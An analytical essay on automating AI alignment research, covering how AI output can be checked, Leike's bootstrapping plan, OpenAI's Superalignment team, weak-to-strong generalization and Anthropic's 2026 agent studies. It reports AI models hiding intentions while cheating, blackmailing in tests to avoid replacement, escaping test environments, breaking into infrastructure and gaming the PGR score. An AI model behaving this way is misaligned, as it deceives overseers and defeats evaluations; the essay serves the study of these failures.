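Mathematical proofs are the easiest kind of research to check. In 2022, Leike imagined an AI that would take a mathematical statement and produce either a proof or a counterexample. Such AIs now exist. A simple program called a proof checker can check the result line by line, so people need not trust the AI or even understand the proof. Point 30 would therefore be wrong as a general claim about AI outputs, because an AI can find a result that no human could, and people can still be sure it is correct.

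People can be sure only of the exact statement that the AI proved. Suppose an AI proves that a model will never disable its monitoring software. A proof checker can confirm that this follows from the definitions, but people have to decide whether "disable" covers flooding the monitor with irrelevant data, and whether the mathematical description matches the real computer. Sometimes nobody knows what statement to prove. Yudkowsky reports in point 23 that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't actively try to get itself shut down. Christiano doesn't consider this strong evidence that the problem is insoluble, but a proof checker can't help with it until somebody finds such a formula.

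Experiments are harder to check, but reviewers can repeat them, change the conditions and see whether the explanation predicts the new results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks that much alignment research can be checked this way and is about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology. In some ways it is easier, because researchers can look inside an AI model, alter it at will and run tests at computer speed. He cites work in which Baker and colleagues trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The intentions disappeared from the text, but the model kept cheating at its tasks. Reviewers would have wrongly accepted the method as a success if they had read only the model's reasoning and not measured the cheating.

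It is not always obvious what else to measure. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, one reader described two measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, which differed about tenfold. Both results were reproducible, so repeating the experiments would not settle the matter. The reader thought that one of them rested on a false assumption and had measured something else. Carlsmith replied that once a person or an AI suggests this explanation, people can probably test it. But the reader worried mainly about what an AI leaves out. People can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing a specific key idea, but they can't check its claim that nothing is missing.

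People have to judge other alignment research without an experiment or proof to support it. Examples include an argument that a certain way of training AI will eventually produce deceptive systems, or an overall strategy for making superintelligence safe. Carlsmith calls this conceptual research, based on how people evaluate the work rather than the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because physicists could test it with mathematics and observation. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, as they do in philosophy or politics, where disagreements can last for centuries.

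Leike similarly says that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given conceptual work is real progress. So two of the leading optimists hold a view of conceptual research fairly close to Yudkowsky's point 38, but they differ from him about how much of it people need to check before AI can help. Carlsmith assumes that the full path to safe superintelligence will require conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher as good as the top human experts without major conceptual advances that they can't test.

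### How many accepted proposals are sound?

Much depends on how well people check the AI's work. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI produces 100 proposals for aligning the next model, of which 10 are sound. A reviewer accepts 90% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones. The reviewer has judged most of the proposals correctly, but has accepted 9 sound ones and 18 unsound ones, so only a third of the accepted proposals are sound.

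Now suppose the company trains the AI on the reviewer's decisions, and the AI gets better at writing proposals the reviewer likes. If 60% of the unsound proposals now pass, the reviewer accepts 54 of them along with the same 9 sound ones, and the share of accepted proposals that are sound falls to one in seven. If the company instead tests proposals experimentally and the tests cut the pass rate for unsound ones to 2%, fewer than two get through on average, and that share rises to about 83%.

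| | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 33% |
| AI optimised to persuade the reviewer | 9 of 10 | 54 of 90 | 14% |
| Reviewer with experiments | 9 of 10 | 1.8 of 90 | 83% |

In general, if a fraction *p* of the proposals is sound and the reviewer accepts a fraction *s* of the sound ones and *f* of the unsound ones, the sound share is

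*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *p* as well as on *f*. If only one proposal in 100 is sound, about 31% of the proposals accepted after the same experiments are sound. In points 38 and 40, Yudkowsky in effect argues that *p* is tiny and *f* is close to *s*, so people learn almost nothing from a proposal's acceptance.

The AI in the second case doesn't need any intention to deceive. A commenter on Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that when developers optimise for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer, they automatically reward strategies that fool the reviewer. Another contributor answered that it was very unclear how serious this would be for alignment research. Leike described how it could happen in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Developers want a model to learn to avoid mistakes, but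 human feedback equally rewards a model that learns to avoid only the mistakes that humans would find. Both lessons lead to the same behaviour on every example that the humans judge correctly.

A second reviewer helps if the two make independent mistakes. In the original example, if both must approve a proposal, 8.1 of the 10 sound proposals and 3.6 of the 90 unsound ones pass, which raises the share of approved proposals that are sound from 33% to 69%. If the reviewers have all the same blind spots, the second adds nothing. Yudkowsky claims in point 20 that people who rate AI outputs make regular, predictable errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

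Developers can estimate *f* by planting flaws. Leike suggests training a model to insert bugs into code and then counting how many of them a reviewer finds. Developers can also give the reviewer an AI assistant, since confirming a bug that the assistant points out is much easier than finding every bug unaided. In an early OpenAI experiment, people who could read an AI's criticisms of a summary found 50% more flaws in it. The planted flaws have to resemble the real ones, because a reviewer might catch 98% of planted bugs and still miss a kind of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

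The share of accepted proposals that must be sound depends on how people use them. If they are choosing ideas for further research, 33% may be enough, because they will discover most of the mistakes later with little harm done. If the safety of a dangerous system rests on a single accepted proposal, even 83% leaves a one-in-six chance that the method is unsound.

### Judging the process as well as the output

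Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it, and reviewers of a proposal can do both. A reader checking a string theory textbook for accuracy can study the physics, or can ask whether the authors have a good reputation and whether other physicists reviewed the book. Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented such a story. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence, because a superintelligence could have invented it.

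This gives a partial answer to point 30. If people have good reason to think an AI is making an honest attempt, they need to catch only its honest mistakes, which is much easier than catching flaws hidden by a clever opponent. In point 31, Yudkowsky objects to this sort of evidence because a deceptive AI would also appear to be making an honest attempt. Carlsmith agrees that the approach depends on detecting or preventing scheming. Developers who can't rule out scheming need separate safeguards against deliberate sabotage.

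To judge the process behind an AI's work, researchers mainly have to learn how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. Suppose physicists can mark problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on level 1 problems and see whether it also does honest, competent work at level 2. If it does, they have some reason to trust it at level 3. Researchers might also look inside the model for signs of deception. But in 2022 Leike warned that developers who rely mainly on a model's good behaviour carrying over, instead of evaluating its work, are "flying blind", because they can't tell when the behaviour stops carrying over.

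To check the output itself, Carlsmith looks to scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge unaided. For example, they might divide a hard question into smaller ones, or listen to two AI systems argue opposite sides. He thinks this approach probably has limits. A crowd of people with no training in physics probably couldn't evaluate a new result in string theory, even after hearing a debate about it. But he points out that for now people only need to judge research at the level of the best human experts, which he expects to be substantially easier than judging vastly superhuman research.

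His plan is to begin with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Once AI can do experimental alignment research as well as the best humans, developers can have it do an enormous amount, and direct much of it at better ways of checking conceptual research. He suggests several experiments:

- Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the AI to reach the same results.
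- They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.
- They could train an AI only on data up to a certain date and score its forecasts of what happened next.
- They could build a simulated society, ask for predictions about it and then run the simulation forward.

This is probably the best available answer to point 38. Yudkowsky says that the field can't recognise good work, and Carlsmith proposes to treat that inability as a research problem on which progress can be measured. The weakness is that each of these experiments needs an answer that somebody already knows or will soon find out. AI debates that help people catch planted mistakes in philosophy may also help them catch unplanted ones in an argument about superintelligence, but researchers would have to rely on the method working there without being able to check.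 Using research done by AIs to decide how far to trust such research is also somewhat circular. This needn't defeat the proposal, because people can check the early experimental steps themselves.

### Is alignment harder to check than capability?

AI work is hard to judge in fields besides alignment. Companies want AI to design products, plan business strategies and find treatments for cancer, and they have to evaluate that work too. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, since it gives companies a commercial reason to solve the problem, and until they do, the problem may slow capability research as well. But he cautions that the solutions may come too late, or only with AI systems that are much more likely to scheme. He adds that mistakes in capability research are usually easier to recover from. If a training run fails, the company can try again, whereas a mistake in the argument that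 a system is safe could be irreversible.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that alignment research may be inherently harder to automate, because a company can ultimately measure its capability research by fairly objective results such as revenue, while people have only their own fallible judgement to assess alignment. If so, no amount of work on automating alignment would remove the difference, and the people who worried least about it would push capabilities forward fastest. The commenter concluded that society would need laws or norms to slow them down. Carlsmith basically agreed that this was very possible, and said that restraint on capabilities would be extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeded.

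*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for UK AISI's alignment team, identifies one possible cause. Alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes developers can safely observe and train on. A company can find out whether a new chip design is faster by building the chip. To test in the same way whether a powerful model would seize control, developers would have to give it a real opportunity, which nobody should do. They have to use artificial opportunities instead, and then judge whether the model believed they were real. Any such difference in feedback would lower *a*/*c*, the speed-up of alignment research relative to that of capability research.

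Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow the release of a system while safety problems they understand remain unsolved, but may allow it when the unsolved problems are obscure or fall into a common blind spot. In a separate comment, Dai applied this to AIs that do alignment research. People can often notice when an AI isn't really trying, because it shows even on easy tasks. An AI that tries hard but isn't good enough may be more dangerous, because its solutions to the hardest problems will look right both to people and to the AI itself. Progress on the problems people can check might then make leaders confident enough to release a system before the others are solved.

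## How are AI systems meant to help align their successors, and have companies backed the plan?

The best-known plan for having AI do alignment research comes from Jan Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (March 2022). Leike considers it possible that people can't solve the whole alignment problem by themselves, but thinks they may only need to build one AI system that is good enough at alignment research, and well enough aligned, to help them align a more capable one. The title compares this system to a minimal viable product, which in business is the simplest version of a product that customers can use.

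Using each generation of AI to help align the next is called bootstrapping. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made some version of it part of their plans.

### What the first system has to be like

The first system has to do alignment research about as well as the best human experts. Leike doesn't think it has to be smarter than them, because AI systems work faster than people and can try many things in parallel. He asks what the best of 100, or of a million, alignment ideas from a future language model would look like. In 2022 the field had more promising projects than people to carry them out, and a system like this would let an organisation do more research by buying computing power.

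The system also has to be aligned enough for the job, though it need not be fully aligned. It can withhold some of what it knows if it sometimes says something helpful, and it doesn't need access to the real world or the open internet. People don't need fundamentally new ideas about alignment if they can recognise a good proposal, perhaps with AI help, but Yudkowsky denies that they can.

The idea that the system could stay isolated no longer fits how AI is used, since research agents now write and run code on their developers' own computers. A system that only suggested ideas would be safer but much less useful. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

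In a July 2023 interview, Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said he expected AI to take over one type of task after another, while people did whatever was left. If AI does 99% of the work almost instantly, researchers can get through 100 times as much, and at 99.9% they can get through 1,000 times as much. The last few tasks therefore matter a great deal, and they are likely to need the most judgement.

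Leike expected the industry to automate ordinary machine-learning work, such as running experiments, regardless of what alignment researchers did. He wanted alignment teams to focus on questions specific to their field, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight, because automation there could speed up alignment more than capabilities.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that a system that can plan, invent new ideas and reason expertly about misalignment already sounds dangerous, and that if people can align it, it's unclear what problem remains for it to solve. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), writing that a human-level alignment researcher is itself an AGI.

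Leike replied that nobody knows the order in which AI systems will acquire these skills, but developers can test for them. They can measure how well a model keeps up a lie, copies itself out of the company's computers or persuades an engineer to help it escape, and compare this with how much it helps with research. He also thought the AI researcher wouldn't need long-term goals. It could do small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and people could combine the results into a project. This might make it less capable than a system trained on the outcomes of whole projects. Leike could accept that, because an internal research tool doesn't have to compete with other companies' chatbots.

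He said that superintelligence would remain an unsolved problem, since it would be far more general than a research assistant and would need a much higher standard of proof. He admitted that nobody knew what a solution would look like.

### How an error could pass to the next generation

Leike wanted the first automated researcher to work out how to align "the next iteration of itself", though he didn't expect it to start on superintelligence straight away. The next version would be a better researcher and could align the one after that. Each step relies on the one before. If every handover has a 99% chance of going well, ten in a row all go well about 90% of the time, but this falls to about 60% if the chance is 95%.

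Those figures treat a handover as a complete success or a complete failure, but an error may be small at first. Suppose the first system gets 1% of its important research decisions wrong in ways that nobody notices. Each successor has *r* times the error rate of the system before it, plus one more percentage point from new mistakes:

next error rate = *r* × current error rate + 1.

If each generation corrects half of what it inherits, *r* is 0.5 and the error rate never rises above 2%. If flawed research instead produces successors that are worse at finding the same flaws, so that *r* is 1.5, the error rate is 2.5% after one handover and about 21% after five. Whether errors die away or grow depends on *r*, which nobody seems to have measured for real alignment research.

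Filan described one way errors might grow. Developers train an AI to criticise other systems' work, then use its criticisms to help train a better critic. If the first critic has learned to write criticisms that merely sound good, the people using it will reward the next critic for the same thing, and more effectively.

Leike called this a valid concern and suggested two ways to measure it. Developers could deliberately train a deceptive model and see how hard it is to get that model past their checks. They could also compare how often a model can distinguish a flawed answer from a sound one with how often it mentions the flaw when asked for criticism. A model that could identify 90% of the flaws but mentioned only 60% would be failing to report many flaws it could detect. This second test misses any flaw the model can't recognise, because such a flaw doesn't add to the gap between the two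 rates.

A system could also pass on its own aims deliberately. Leike gave the example of an AI proposing a technique that would give more power to itself or a related AI if people adopted it. He therefore wanted developers to keep some tests out of training, because a model trained on a test may learn only to pass it.

### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

OpenAI adopted the proposal as a company programme in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) stated that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that OpenAI had no way of reliably steering or controlling one. A new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step.

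OpenAI divided the work of aligning the first researcher into three parts:

1. **A scalable training method.** AI systems would help people evaluate difficult work, and the team would study how a model's behaviour carries over to tasks that people can't supervise.
2. **Validation.** Automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. **A stress test.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught them.

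The stress test is like planting bugs in code to see whether a reviewer finds them. It has the same limit, because it covers only the kinds of misalignment that researchers know how to produce.

OpenAI gave itself until mid-2027, four years, to solve the problem. It said a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced other experts, and it promised to share the results widely, including for use on other companies' models. It acknowledged in a footnote that future models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

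OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. This was a large commitment in 2023, but the amount was fixed. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later, when the team would most need it to run automated researchers.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

The team's best-known work, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023), studied whether a supervisor can train a model more capable than itself. The researchers had no superhuman AI to experiment on, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system.

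They first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task. The teacher then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model, the student, on those labels. Finally they trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling, the best it could be expected to do. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

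PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

In the experiments, the students consistently beat their teachers, although they could have learned to copy them, mistakes included. A large model has already learned a great deal before this training starts, so it may need the labels only to tell which part of its knowledge to use. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was only as good as GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confident answers. On chess puzzles, the best method was a small version of Leike's plan, in which models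 of intermediate size passed the supervision up from the weakest to the strongest.

The results were much worse when the task was to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. This is discouraging because companies use such predictions to align their models. No method worked well in every setting, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

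They also listed two reasons why the real problem might be harder. A superhuman model will probably know a lot about how people think, so it may imitate its human supervisors' errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4 had also been trained on plenty of human-level work on tasks like these, whereas a superhuman model will have no superhuman examples to learn from.

Calculating PGR also requires the correct answers, which researchers have in an experiment but won't have for the questions that matter most. A high PGR shows that weak labels can draw out what a model knows when it has no reason to hide it, but this may be weak evidence about a scheming model. Still, PGR is a number that an AI researcher can try to raise, and Anthropic later used it for that purpose.

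### The end of the team

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever left the company, Leike resigned days later, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised share, according to about half a dozen people familiar with it. They said the team's regular budget was far smaller and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One of them said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

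These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They described an approach that put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theories about future ones.

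Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned days later, which would mean the programme depended on Sutskever's standing in the company. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. If so, OpenAI never gave the programme the priority it had announced.

Either way, the team never had the resources to try bootstrapping properly, so what happened to the team is weak evidence about whether bootstrapping would work. It is better evidence about how far to trust a company's promise to provide those resources.

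### The plan at Anthropic

Leike took the project to Anthropic, where his team studies how to align an automated alignment researcher, according to a copy of his personal page on Longterm Wiki. The idea fits Anthropic's broader strategy. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the company, says developers should largely solve alignment for the first systems that can automate large parts of research. He also calls staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority in the early period, because safety researchers need access to the best models.

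Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a way to cope with an imperfect first system. The company would build safeguards that let it notice a misaligned model and correct course, as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. In the example above, these safeguards would have to keep *r* below 1.

By January 2026, Leike was more optimistic than he had ever been. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls being nervous a year earlier. Companies had begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and some of the resulting models cheated on coding tests, lied, or blackmailed people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. He wrote an internal memo about this that he now says "didn't age well".

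He changed his mind mainly because of Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI tries to get a model to misbehave and another judges what happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than the Claude models from May, and Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. Fairly simple additions to the training data had cut blackmail and similar behaviour to almost nothing.

Leike also thought that a human-level automated researcher was in sight. Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts of models' behaviour, and it had passed the team's interview on research brainstorming. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This implies that they thought AI raised productivity by between about a ninth and a third, enough for the remaining staff to match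 the full team without it. Less than a year later, Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold gain, which suggests that the tools had improved a lot, though the two polls asked different people different questions.

Leike's goal is still the one from 2022. Anthropic has to build a model that is as good at alignment research as his team, and that the team trusts more than itself to do the research well, but it doesn't have to align a superintelligence directly. He expects people to be able to follow such a model's work, since alignment research is their own field. He also argues that if people could work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that people could, or that the automated researcher would finish before somebody built a superintelligence.

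Leike acknowledges in the essay that developers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Many current methods won't work in the same way once developers can't do that. Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to extend scalable oversight to hard fuzzy tasks, which include automated alignment research, and made little progress.

To get around this problem, he proposes starting with the parts of alignment that can be scored, such as PGR, audit results and the success rate of simulated attacks on safeguards. Where models lack judgement about which experiments are worth doing, developers can let them try many and then repeat the most interesting ones. He warns that capabilities may improve so fast that little time remains for this work. He also points out that because models are easy to steer, it would be easy to make an equally capable malicious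 version of Claude.

The audits are the weakest part of Leike's case, because a model may recognise them. He considers such recognition a minor factor, partly because Anthropic removed some training data that had made Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests, and the model also became less misaligned. But the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 came after the improvement in the audits, so the models went wrong in another way after developers had greatly reduced the bad behaviour they knew how to measure.

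*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* rejects the whole approach without going into such details. It argues that by relying on AI, companies admit that alignment is too hard for them. They don't know how hard it is, and they propose to solve it with a technique nobody has used. This is a good reason to worry, but unaided human research has never aligned a superintelligence either, so the argument is a stronger case for delaying superintelligence than for doing the research without AI.

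### Would companies use the labour for alignment?

Even if bootstrapping works, a company has to choose to do it. Critics point out that AI companies already have most of their human researchers work on capabilities. These critics see no reason to expect companies to use human-level AIs differently. The leading company will probably have a rival a few months behind it, and can always say that it will turn to alignment once its lead is secure.

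Companies might answer that today's systems aren't very dangerous and that they will change their priorities when the danger is greater. The critics reply that a company could make this more believable by moving more of its resources to safety now.

A better answer is that companies may not need to change their priorities. If the research workforce grows enormously and alignment keeps its share, the alignment workforce grows by the same factor. Alignment may also benefit more from the extra labour than capability research, which is more likely to run short of computing power. In the 2023 interview, Leike argued that automation would help alignment more because its research community is smaller. But this follows only if alignment gets more than its existing share of the AI labour.

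Suppose a company has 50 alignment researchers and 950 capability researchers, and gains AI labour equal to another 9,000 people. Suppose also, as in the earlier examples, that the speed of capability research grows with the square root of labour and that of alignment research with labour to the power 0.8. The ratio *a*/*c*, the speed-up of alignment research relative to that of capability research, then depends heavily on how the company divides the new labour:

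| Share of AI labour given to alignment | Growth in alignment labour | Growth in capability labour | *a* | *c* | *a*/*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8 times | 10.4 times | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 5% (same as for people) | 10 times | 10 times | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 91 times | 5.7 times | 36.9 | 2.4 | 15.4 |

In the earlier example of 36 months of alignment work and 24 months until danger, *a*/*c* had to exceed 1.5. With these invented numbers, a company succeeds if it keeps its present proportions and fails if alignment's share falls to 1%. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that AI is as good at alignment research as at capability research.

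Outsiders can't yet see how companies divide AI labour between alignment and capabilities research. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of their own. It broke down the agents' output by activity, such as writing code or analysing experiments, but didn't separate alignment work from capabilities work.

According to the same report, OpenAI restricted Astra, its newest class of model, in August. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, but researchers used more on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that computing power will naturally shift to other uses when new controls come in. Holding back a dangerous model therefore doesn't by itself direct computing power to alignment research.

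A published figure for alignment's share might not settle much either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress in alignment and monitoring has usually been closely tied to general progress in AI. His examples include training on human feedback, which was crucial to the first AI assistants. If he is right, a company could classify much of its ordinary product work as alignment research.

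### What the current plans commit companies to

OpenAI still intends to build the automated researcher. Pachocki puts this first among the company's three main aims, together with using the researcher to work on alignment and finding ways to keep people involved. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to build a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, about eight months after the Superalignment team's mid-2027 deadline for solving the core problems of aligning superintelligence.

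OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors with little human help. It promises to slow or stop work on any system it can't make safe enough. The 2023 plan reserved a share of computing power for alignment, but neither *Research acceleration* nor *An Alien Mind* does.

Pachocki also confirms part of the critics' point about competition. He writes that OpenAI focuses on self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, although he doubts that greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the field as a whole. His strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it means responding to the danger of powerful AI by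 building more of it.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped one of its main commitments, a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. An executive said it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The revised Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company expects to do regardless of what its rivals do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. The policy also requires the company to describe its concrete safety plans. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* publicly describes plans for some of the most important goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy, so outsiders should at least be able to notice when the company misses one.

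Both companies have recently given up some speed for safety, which is better evidence of commitment than a promise. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now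 moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Many of the first group came from the teams that train its models, so the move shifts effort away from capabilities. But Amodei didn't say in the announcement how many of these people will work on alignment rather than security, or how Anthropic will divide its much larger workforce of AI agents.

Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to recognise that point, or to stop if it does.

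## What have automated alignment researchers achieved?

Leike suggested that developers begin automating alignment research with problems whose results a program can score. Anthropic tried this in two studies in 2026, and in both the agents' methods outscored those of human researchers. Other groups have tested similar agents on research that has no such score, with much worse results.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

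In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with a weak teacher, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023. The agents tried to raise the PGR, the share of the performance gap that a method recovers.

The teacher and the student were both open models from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student, a newer model, had 4 billion. Both are tiny by current standards, so a training run took less than two hours. Each example was a pair of chatbot replies to the same request, and the student had to learn which was better. OpenAI's methods had done badly on a task of this kind. The test mixed new examples from the same collections with examples from two others, and the researchers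 removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, so the student did almost as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Together, the agents worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000. They proposed ideas, decided which experiments to run, wrote the code, sent predictions to a separate server for scoring, and shared what they learned on a forum.

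One of the simpler methods they found has a PGR of 0.68 and mainly changes the order in which the student sees the examples:

1. The teacher labels every example and gives its confidence in each label.
2. The student trains twice on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident.
3. The same student then trains three times on all the examples, with a setting that makes each one change it only half as much.

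Suppose the teacher labels 65% of examples correctly overall, but 78% of the half where it is most confident and only 52% of the other half, which is barely better than guessing. The student learns the reliable pattern first, and the smaller changes in the last step help stop the bad labels from erasing it.

Other methods were more elaborate. One with a PGR of 0.93 searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to correlate with the truth, gave more weight to labels that agreed with it, and combined the answers of sixteen trained copies. Wen and colleagues could still follow such methods, and understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This is some evidence for Leike's view that research is easier to check than to produce. Wen and colleagues expect the agents' ideas to become harder to verify if developers reward only results.

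The agents did much better when the researchers started them in different directions. Each agent received a vague suggestion, such as using tools for examining the model's internals or changing how much each example counts. Another team of nine received none and soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that team still reached almost three times the human PGR.

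The agents performed worse under stricter guidance. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps from idea to full experiment, the agents rushed into training runs that used a lot of compute. Without the sequence, they often ran a small test first to see whether an idea's main assumption held.

The comparison with the two researchers is uneven because they tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The costs were probably closer, since 112 hours would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers in its next study. The agents achieved far more for roughly the same money, but nobody knows what the researchers would have achieved with seven times as long.

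### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. The PGR of 0.97 may therefore overstate the best method's performance. To check this, Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to new data, where the student had to judge whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They changed the settings but not the methods.

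The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

In the only attempt to use this research on a production model, the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues give its PGR as 0.78, so the best method remains untested at that scale. They attribute the failure to a weak signal from the base model and think a better way of questioning the model might have worked.

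The agents also cheated by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, keeping the luckiest of many similar training runs, and getting correct answers without using the teacher or the student. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they changed the set-up to block one, the agents found others. Cheating was so easy on mathematics and code that the researchers used only the chat data for the main search.

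Testing on somewhat different data is the usual way to catch a method that exploits such patterns, but it wasn't enough here. Some of the tricks for mathematics and code also worked on the harder problems the researchers had held back, because those problems contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend testing every method on entirely new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures

PGR is a stand-in for a future problem, but some alignment failures already occur in today's models and can be tested for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train models to stop ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

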